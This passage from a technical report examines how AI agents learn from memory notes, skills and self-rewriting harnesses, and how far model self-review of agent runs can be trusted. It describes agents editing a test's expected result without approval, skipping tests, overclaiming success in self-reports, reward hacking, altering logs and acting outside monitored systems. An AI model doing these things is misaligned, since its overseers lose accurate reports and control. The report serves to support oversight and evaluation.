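Anthropic published more evidence on 6 November 2026 in the article *The components of agent memory*. One test used questions about databases from CL-Bench, a benchmark for learning over time. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a Chinese news report on the article, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without it.

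Other tests used the video game Pokémon Red, in which players earn badges as they progress. According to Qubit's Hungarian report *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7 had filled 413 files with almost a million characters of notes and earned one badge after about 10,000 steps. At one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move in the game. Claude Fable 5 had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and earned four badges. Anthropic credits Fable's habit of recording only what the game didn't show on screen, such as strategies it had tried. But Fable is also a much newer model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from better notes.

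In a later part of the game, one false note wasted many steps. The player has to cross a cave from west to east. Claude had wrongly noted that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. It fell from the same ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same notes. The model compared them with the word-for-word log, corrected the location and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

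This is one example from a game, but it shows why the raw log should outlast the notes. The log contained the correct location, so the model could detect the error in its note. Many lessons are harder to check this way because they record an event accurately but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude built a wiki from about 350,000 company documents. IT之家 reports that the share of 25 questions Claude answered well enough rose from 13 to 48 percent as the number of sessions used to build the wiki grew from 2 to 128. Combining the wiki with a search tool raised the overall score from 54 to 61 percent. More experience can improve a memory store when the task is to organise facts that stay available for checking.

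### How a false lesson protects itself

Suppose the invented agent has a tool that renames a function throughout the code. The tool works 90 percent of the time, and renaming by hand works 80 percent of the time. The tool happens to fail on its first use, so the agent saves the note "The rename tool breaks the code. Rename by hand."

The failure really happened, so checking the note against the log won't expose the mistake. Later runs follow the note and avoid the tool, so they produce no evidence in the tool's favour. Whenever renaming by hand works, the note seems correct. The agent now fails at renaming twice as often as it would with the tool, and its new traces won't show this.

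The problem can grow with experience. Suppose an agent has 20 tools, each of which works 90 percent of the time and is better than the alternative. If the agent abandons a tool after its first failure, it will lose about 2 tools after using each one once. By the time it has had the chance to use each tool ten times, it will have lost about 13, because the chance of at least one failure in ten uses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

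A false lesson that recommends an action is easier to catch. If the note had said "Always use the rename tool" and the tool were bad, each run would add another failure to the log. Lessons that tell an agent to avoid something therefore need more scrutiny.

The note about the time-zone test has the same defect, since a skipped test can't pass. An engineer could check whether the test is unreliable by running it 20 times on the unchanged code from 3 March. If it failed all 20 times, the fault would be consistent, and quite possibly in the export code. The harness could also run every skipped test in the background after the agent finishes and log the results, so that the agent's decision to skip a test would no longer hide the evidence.

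Errors can also spread from note to note. In a later run, the agent might read that the time-zone test is unreliable and save a broader note, "Tests that involve dates are unreliable." In another run, it might add, "Date tests often fail for no reason." A reviewer who counted notes without checking their sources would find three that agree, although all three stem from one failure.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

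A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a certain kind of work. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares how agents do on the same tasks with and without skills. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills with at most three modules did better than larger bundles.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports that in an earlier version of the benchmark with 86 tasks, skills that models wrote for themselves lowered the average pass rate by 1.3 points compared with no skills. But *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the models wrote these skills after seeing the task and used them immediately. A model doing this can mostly write down what it already knows, so it is unsurprising that the skills added little. The result doesn't show whether an agent could write a useful skill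 from hundreds of its own traces.

A good skill helps only if the agent loads it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that agents often failed to load available curated skills, and that irrelevant skills made this worse. When agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills that didn't include the curated ones, they did little better than with no skills. If the invented agent wrote a skill after every ticket, it would soon have trouble finding the few good ones.

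### Changing the procedure for improvement

In most of these systems, people decide how the agent learns from its past, for instance by writing the prompt that tells a reviewer what to look for. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change this procedure too. A hyperagent is a single program in which a task agent does the work and a meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. The underlying language model doesn't change.

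The system keeps an archive of all the versions it has made. In each round, it picks earlier versions, favoring those that scored well and have few working descendants. Each one writes a modified version of itself, which the system tests and adds to the archive. The researchers ran this for 100 rounds on two kinds of task and repeated the experiment five times. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In robotics, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows median scores on new tasks.

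| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent with a fixed improvement procedure | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagent with an editable improvement procedure | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Earlier self-improving system, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 overstates the improvement in reviewing. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early gain came from learning that format. If half the papers had been accepted, random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5. The editable procedure still clearly beat the fixed one, but its lead over the system that people had customised could be due to chance.

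The researchers then moved the evolved meta agents to a new domain, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. After 50 rounds with no further changes to the meta agent, the original one produced a median score of 0 and the transferred ones produced 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave almost the same result, 0.620, so the benefit came from the improvement procedure and not from the old task skills. But formatting failures again explain the starting score of zero. When the hyperagents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, the transferred ones reached 0.640 and the new ones 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The evolved procedure seems to have sped up early improvement, but there is no clear sign that it raised the final score.

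When the system started from a published grader that already worked, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 percent, which is a fairer measure of progress.

The improvements that hyperagents invented included a program for tracking scores and a memory for insights and plans. Both are common in self-review and carry known risks. In one saved entry, a hyperagent described version 55 as the most accurate at paper review, with 63 percent, compared with 61 percent for version 64. It then recommended combining the strengths of both versions, although a difference of two papers on a 100-paper test may not reflect a real gap in accuracy.

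In the main experiments, the hyperagents couldn't change how the system tested them or chose which versions to build on. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say this makes the experiments safer and more stable. It also prevents an agent from raising its score by making its tests easier, though an agent can still learn to exploit weaknesses in the tasks it trains on.

### Comparisons with simple repetition

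Searching for a better harness takes many runs, which a company could instead use to attempt each task several times. Wang and colleagues compared these options on 89 command-line tasks, with a budget of five attempts per task. In one setting, the model could rely only on its own judgment, while in the other it could use the tests that determine whether a solution is correct. The table shows results averaged across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

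| Method | Own judgment only (%) | With tests, solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Repeated revision of the solution | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than leaving the harness unchanged. GPT-5.4 had the largest drop, from 75.3 to 69.7 percent. With tests, most of the gain from evolution came from having several attempts, since a single attempt succeeded only 69.7 percent of the time on average.

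A new harness could still be worthwhile if it helped with later tasks, because the company would pay for the search only once. To check this, Wang and colleagues evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose the best using 10 others and tested them on the remaining 34. The new harnesses scored 63.2 percent on average, the same as the old ones.

Long games gave a different result. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, where agents have to discover the rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could update its memory, and 77.5 when it could also change its skills and tools. The games gave frequent feedback, and the agent adapted to one game at a time. The result supports changing a harness during a long task, but it doesn't show that the changes would help with the next task.

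In *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues did find gains on new tasks. Their method links each proposed change to its evidence and later results. With GPT-5 mini, it raised the average completion rate on three benchmarks from 33.0 to 44.6 percent. A reviewer with the full history but no such links reached 40.1 percent. Model weakness can't fully explain why the two studies differ. A weaker model with a low starting score leaves more room for a better harness, but GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest model in Wang and colleagues' test, gained nothing on new tasks. The studies also used different search methods and mostly different benchmarks.

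Higher scores can also mean that an agent has become more reliable at tasks it could already do. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separated this from new ability by giving agents many attempts at each task. On 100 legal classification tasks, an improved harness raised a small model's single-attempt success rate by 25.1 points. Of that gain, 21.0 points came from tasks the model could already solve at least once in 64 attempts with the old harness. Seven tasks became solvable with the new harness, and four stopped being solvable.

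A harness can make a model more capable by giving it information it lacked. One agent had to find out who produced the film *Blow Out*. The old harness kept using the question as its search query and never found the relevant page in 128 attempts. The new harness searched for a name it had just learned, found the page in 125 of its attempts, and led to the right answer in 122. On hard questions overall, though, neither of the two selected harnesses matched a larger model with the original harness.

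Better reliability would be valuable in itself for the invented company, since each ticket normally gets one attempt. The company should still compare any new harness with the cheaper option of rerunning the agent when a ticket fails its tests.

### Seven more successes in a hundred runs

Suppose the invented company adds the instruction about expected test results. The agent succeeded in 70 of the 100 runs before the change and succeeds in 77 of the 100 after it. The difference in success rates, with its 95 percent margin of error, is:

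0.07 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.77 × 0.23/100) ≈ 0.07 ± 0.12

The true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 19. A useless instruction would produce an apparent gain of at least 7 points about 15 percent of the time. If the company tested ten useless instructions, it would have about an 80 percent chance of seeing at least one such gain.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 70 to 77 percent, the company needs this many runs on each side:

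*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 620

At 400 tickets a month, 1,240 runs take about three months. The model, the harness or the mix of tickets may change in that time, and a before-and-after comparison couldn't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the instruction. The harness can avoid this by randomizing, for each ticket, whether the agent sees the instruction, so that any other change affects both groups.

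The company can learn faster by measuring something more directly tied to the lesson, such as the share of runs with a skipped test. If deleting the time-zone note lowered that share from 10.8 to 2.7 percent, about 150 runs with the note and 150 without it would be enough to detect the drop. That would show that the agent skips fewer tests, but not that customers get better software.

Rerunning old tickets with and without the change can also help if most tickets turn out the same way each time. If the two runs gave different results on only 15 percent of tickets, the company could detect a seven-point gain with about 240 tickets. It would need more tickets if the agent's results varied more from run to run.

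### Adopting, dating and retiring a lesson

A lesson should come with a record of why the company adopted it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues divide this record into evidence, a hypothesis, an intervention and an outcome. The invented company could use the same structure for its instruction about tests:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Steps 18, 38 and 41 of the refund run, and two other runs with similar edits |
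| Hypothesis | The agent assumes a failing test is out of date, even when its own change caused the failure |
| Intervention | Add "Ask before changing the result that a test expects" |
| Prediction | Unapproved edits of this kind fall from 12 to 4 or fewer in 400 runs |
| Outcome | To be added after 400 runs |
| Versions and dates | Model and harness versions, adopted 1 April, expires 1 July |

A general rule should be based on evidence from at least several independent runs. A single run can justify recording what happened as an observation, or adding an urgent safeguard if the possible harm is serious. A person should approve any lesson that tells the agent to skip a check or avoid a tool, because an agent that follows it may stop producing the evidence that would show the lesson is wrong.

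The recorded outcome should also include whether the change took effect. If the agent never loaded a new skill, an unchanged success rate is not evidence about the skill's quality. Zhang, Liu and colleagues record this separately, along with the tasks that the change fixed, broke or left alone. They also keep the measured result separate from its interpretation, so a later experiment can overturn the explanation without altering the original data.

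The date and versions matter because a lesson that is right when the agent writes it can be wrong a few months later. An engineer may repair the rename tool, or a new model may no longer make the mistake an instruction was meant to prevent. When a lesson expires, the company should remove it unless recent evidence supports keeping it. The company should review lessons before they expire if it adopts a new model or makes a major change to the harness.

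Runs without the lesson can provide that evidence. The harness could withhold the lesson from a random tenth of tickets, provided the lesson doesn't guard against serious harm. If that tenth came to 40 tickets a month, the company would need about nine months to detect a seven-point effect, compared with three if it withheld the lesson from half. Withholding it from a tenth is better suited to catching a lesson that does great harm or to tracking a measure that responds quickly.

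The company should archive retired lessons, with the reason for removing each one, where the agent doesn't see them during normal work. Otherwise, the agent could write the same note again the next time the time-zone test fails, and the reviewer would have no record that the company had already tested and rejected it.

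## Testing whether the self-review can be trusted

Suppose the invented company adopts a lesson, and the share of runs that a model reviewer flags as faulty then falls from 15 to 11 percent. The agent may have improved, or the reviewer may have become worse at detecting faults. To tell which, the company has to measure how often the reviewer is wrong.

### Measuring the reviewer's errors

A reviewer can miss a fault or flag a faultless run, so engineers measure its accuracy with two rates. Sensitivity is the share of faulty runs it flags, and specificity is the share of faultless runs it leaves unflagged. To estimate both, engineers label a random sample of runs as faulty or faultless and compare their labels with the review. They should label the runs before seeing the review, because a flag would prompt them to look harder for a fault, and an approval might lead them to stop early.

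The sample has to include runs the review didn't flag, because engineers can't calculate sensitivity without knowing how many of those are faulty. Medicine has the same problem, because doctors usually confirm only positive results, as Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*.

The sample should consist of the agent's own recent runs, in the format the reviewer normally receives, because reviewers can do much better on other models' work than on their own.

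People's labels contain errors too. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) analyses data in which two experts agreed on 89.3 percent of the 84 web-agent runs they both labelled. If a second engineer labels part of the sample, the company can see how much of the review's apparent error might come from the labels.

### Planting known faults

A random sample usually contains few faulty runs. If it has only 18, an estimate that the reviewer catches 60 percent of faulty runs could be off by more than 20 percentage points either way. Engineers can create more faulty runs by introducing an error into one step of a good run, then check whether the reviewer flags the result.

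Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this method on a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced correct runs, and a program made copies with one fault each, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check. Mohammadi then compared each faulty copy with its original:

paired discrimination = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their originals flagged

One judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, read only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faults in four categories, but it flagged the original runs equally often. These faults hadn't changed the reply, so the judge received the same text for the faulty copy and the original, and its paired discrimination was zero. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. A smaller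 model flagged 397 of all 400 runs, so it couldn't tell good runs from bad despite a sensitivity of 99 percent.

The judge that read every step still missed most of the invented promises that ended some faulty copies, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." It caught one of the four wordings all 8 times, but the other three only once in 42 cases. A test that used only one wording could therefore have suggested near-perfect detection or almost none.

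Planted faults can also be easier to spot than natural ones. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model do the support work in 60 runs and then review them. A rule-checking program found faults in 13 runs, all of which had stopped too early. The model flagged only 6 of those 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. The 7 it missed ended with replies that made the case sound resolved, which none of the planted ones did. With so few runs, the experiment can't show whether the model missed them because they were harder to spot or because it had made the mistakes itself. Planted faults can show what a reviewer can't detect at all, but the company needs natural ones to estimate sensitivity in daily use.

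### Correcting the flagged rate

Rogan and Gladen worked out how to correct for a test's errors in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. In a review, the flagged runs include some that are faulty and some that are not:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

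Solving for the true rate gives their correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the review flags 60 of 400 runs, or 15 percent, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is then 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 18 percent, or about 73 runs.

| | Faulty | Faultless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 44 | 16 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 29 | 311 | 340 |
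| All | 73 | 327 | 400 |

The review missed about 29 faulty runs. The 16 false alarms partly offset these misses in the total number of flagged runs, so the flagged rate makes the review look more accurate than its individual verdicts are.

The denominator, 0.55, is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of faultless runs flagged. If these shares are equal, the denominator is zero and the flags carry no information about the true rate, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The formula can also give an impossible negative fault rate, as it would if the invented review flagged fewer than 20 runs. This could happen by chance or because the specificity was no longer 0.95.

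### A better score from a worse reviewer

Now suppose the company shortens the reviewer's prompt, and the reviewer's sensitivity falls to 0.40. The agent behaves as before, with 73 faulty runs in the next 400. The review flags 45 runs, of which 29 are faulty and 16 are faultless. The flagged rate drops from 15 to about 11 percent, so the agent seems to have improved.

Correcting this figure with the old sensitivity still gives a wrong estimate of the true rate, about 12 percent. Getting 18 percent again requires the new sensitivity.

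To detect such a change, the company can keep a fixed set of labelled runs and have the reviewer judge them again each month. If the reviewer flags fewer of the faulty runs than before, it has changed. But Li points out that a fixed set can't reveal errors caused by the agent's new work. A new version of the agent may make mistakes that are harder to notice, so sensitivity can fall even if the reviewer stays the same.

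Li studied patches that 35 public versions of a coding agent, using different models and settings, wrote for the same 250 software issues. The same three judges assessed the patches from every version, and the projects' tests showed which ones worked. One judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, rejected between 31 and 98 percent of the failing patches, depending on the version, with a median of 60 percent. Among failing patches for the same issues, all three judges more often accepted those from more capable versions. The same pattern appeared across eight configurations of another coding agent, but this doesn't prove that greater capability caused the judges' errors.

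These differences make it risky to reuse old error rates. When Li corrected each new version's score with its predecessor's error rates, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction made the result worse in 59 of 60 comparisons. The formula divides any mismatch in the error rates by a denominator that was typically only 0.19 to 0.38 for these judges, which magnifies the mismatch roughly three to five times.

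*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure in a comparison of two models' answers to biology questions. Using one set of error rates for both models could give a confident result that favoured the wrong model. With Google's Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the denominator was 0.18 for answers from an older Gemma model and 0.53 for answers from a Qwen model. Favouritism within the Gemma family doesn't seem to explain the gap, because a Mistral judge had a similar one.

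### Uncertainty in the error rates

Edwards and colleagues illustrate how much the corrected rate can depend on a few labels. In a survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. A second false positive would have put the corrected rate below zero. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn against treating such error rates as exact.

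The uncertainty has three sources: the number of runs reviewed, the number of faulty runs used to estimate sensitivity, and the number of faultless runs used to estimate specificity. Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance has a term for each:

variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*r*] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *f* is the flagged rate in *n* runs, *t* is the corrected rate, *s* is the sensitivity estimated from *m* faulty runs, and *c* is the specificity estimated from *r* faultless runs. Suppose the invented company's error rates come from 200 labelled runs, 40 faulty and 160 faultless. The 95 percent interval for the month's fault rate is then about 9 to 28 percent, or 35 to 111 runs.

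If the engineers had instead labelled 200 of this month's runs at random, they could have estimated the fault rate to within about 5 points without using the review. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when a model judge is worth using for this purpose. By their formula, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 percent before a corrected model score can be more precise than the same number of human labels, even if the model reviews an unlimited number of cases. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met their condition, though one judge did on another benchmark.

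Human labels and the review can also be combined. Prediction-powered inference starts with the fault rate in a labelled sample and adjusts it if the sample contains more or fewer flagged runs than the whole month:

estimate = fault rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in all runs − flagged rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the review agrees with the labels, and is near zero for a useless reviewer. Suppose engineers label 100 of the month's 400 runs and find 20 faulty, while the review flagged 17 of those 100. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 0.20 + 0.6 × (0.15 − 0.17) = 0.188, or 18.8 percent.

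Rogan and Gladen's correction still works when the fault rate changes, as long as the reviewer's error rates don't. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need error rates measured earlier, but Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it is biased if the labelled runs have a different fault rate from the runs under study. Labelling a fresh random sample of runs each month avoids this bias.

Adding the review may make the estimated fault rate only slightly more precise. In Li's simulated comparisons of two agent versions, with 80 labelled tasks, a tuned form of this method narrowed the average interval from 14.9 to 14.2 points. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the human sample, and the review is more useful for finding particular faulty runs.

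### Faults that survive repeated reviews

A model that reviews the same run several times tends to miss the same faults each time. If each review missed 40 percent of faults independently, three reviews would all miss only about 6 percent (0.4³). Mohammadi tried a majority vote among three reviews by the same model, and the vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. In 32 of those 42 cases, none of the three reviews had flagged the run. If the invented review's 29 misses followed that pattern, all three reviews would miss about 22 of them.

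Using different models helps, but their mistakes overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors also correlate with those of another kind of automatic judge. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models read a teammate's behaviour. Four different Claude models all misread it in 7.5 percent of cases, compared with 9.0 percent for copies of one Claude model.

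*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that a panel of judges can't expose an error that every member accepts. Finding such an error takes evidence from outside the panel. In the refund ticket, for example, running the original refund test would reveal the wrong amount even if every model approved the edited test.

### Missing events and editable records

Suppose the invented agent writes a script to email a customer through a program the harness doesn't monitor. The trace looks the same whether or not the script sends the email. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) states mathematically that if a fault leaves the judge's input unchanged, a judge relying only on that input can't distinguish the faulty run from the correct one. The same is true of a human who reads only the trace.

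An agent that can edit its log can remove evidence, even by accident. For example, it might delete the record of a failed test run while tidying temporary files, and a reviewer would see only the successful run. To prevent this, the harness can send each event to storage the agent can't access before returning the tool's result to the model.

Each log entry can also include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the sequence. The company has to keep a copy of the latest code elsewhere, because anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate all the codes. It should also compare the log with records in other systems. If the ticket system shows that the agent closed 412 tickets but the log contains 400 runs, at least 12 runs are missing.

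Outside checks can contradict an agent's own account even when nobody has altered the log. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), Mini-SWE-Agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, reported success on 100 percent of its tasks, but manual checks of its submitted results confirmed 57 percent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of the misaligned episodes found, not of all sessions.

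It is less clear how much an agent's claims mislead a reviewer. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. But Li randomly varied whether three judges saw a coding agent's closing message, and found no sign that the message made them accept more failing patches.

### Dividing the work

The invented company can add three kinds of outside evidence to its self-review.

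| Addition | What it helps to find | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent log | Events that the agent omitted or altered | Actions outside the monitored systems |
| Different model | Faults that the agent's own model overlooks | Faults that both models overlook |
| Human reader | Conflicts with policies or intentions that nobody wrote down | Faults hidden in a long trace or missing from it |

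A decision needs more outside review when a mistake would be more serious. In their deployment checklist, Huo and colleagues ask organisations to decide which of an agent's actions need human approval beforehand, which need review afterwards and which need neither. They also recommend that experts regularly read a sample of traces. The company can similarly limit which decisions may rest on self-review alone.

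A team can act on self-review alone when a wrong decision would have minor consequences and can be reversed, and when something other than the reviewer will reveal the mistake. For example, the harness could start a second attempt at each of the 60 flagged tickets in a separate copy of the code. About 16 attempts would be unnecessary, but the harness could run the original tests on both versions and keep the first if the second did worse.

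For most other work, the review can sort runs for people to read. Engineers who read the 60 flagged runs would find about 44 faulty ones, compared with 11 in 60 runs chosen at random. They should still sample the unflagged runs, because about one in 12 of those is faulty.

The company should not rely on self-review to rule out rare, serious faults. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's data in 10 of 10,000 runs. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the review would flag 6 of the deletions among about 500 false alarms and miss the other 4. The harness should block deletions of customer data until a person approves them.

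Self-review also shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether a new version of the agent is better than the old one. In Li's study of coding agents, the judges rated the new version as better in eight of 60 comparisons where the tests couldn't establish an improvement. In a separate test of customer-service agents, GPT-6 Sol confidently rated one agent above another whose success rate was nine points higher, because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark didn't score.

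If the reviewer's model or prompt changes, or the agent changes, the company should label new runs before letting the review make decisions alone again.
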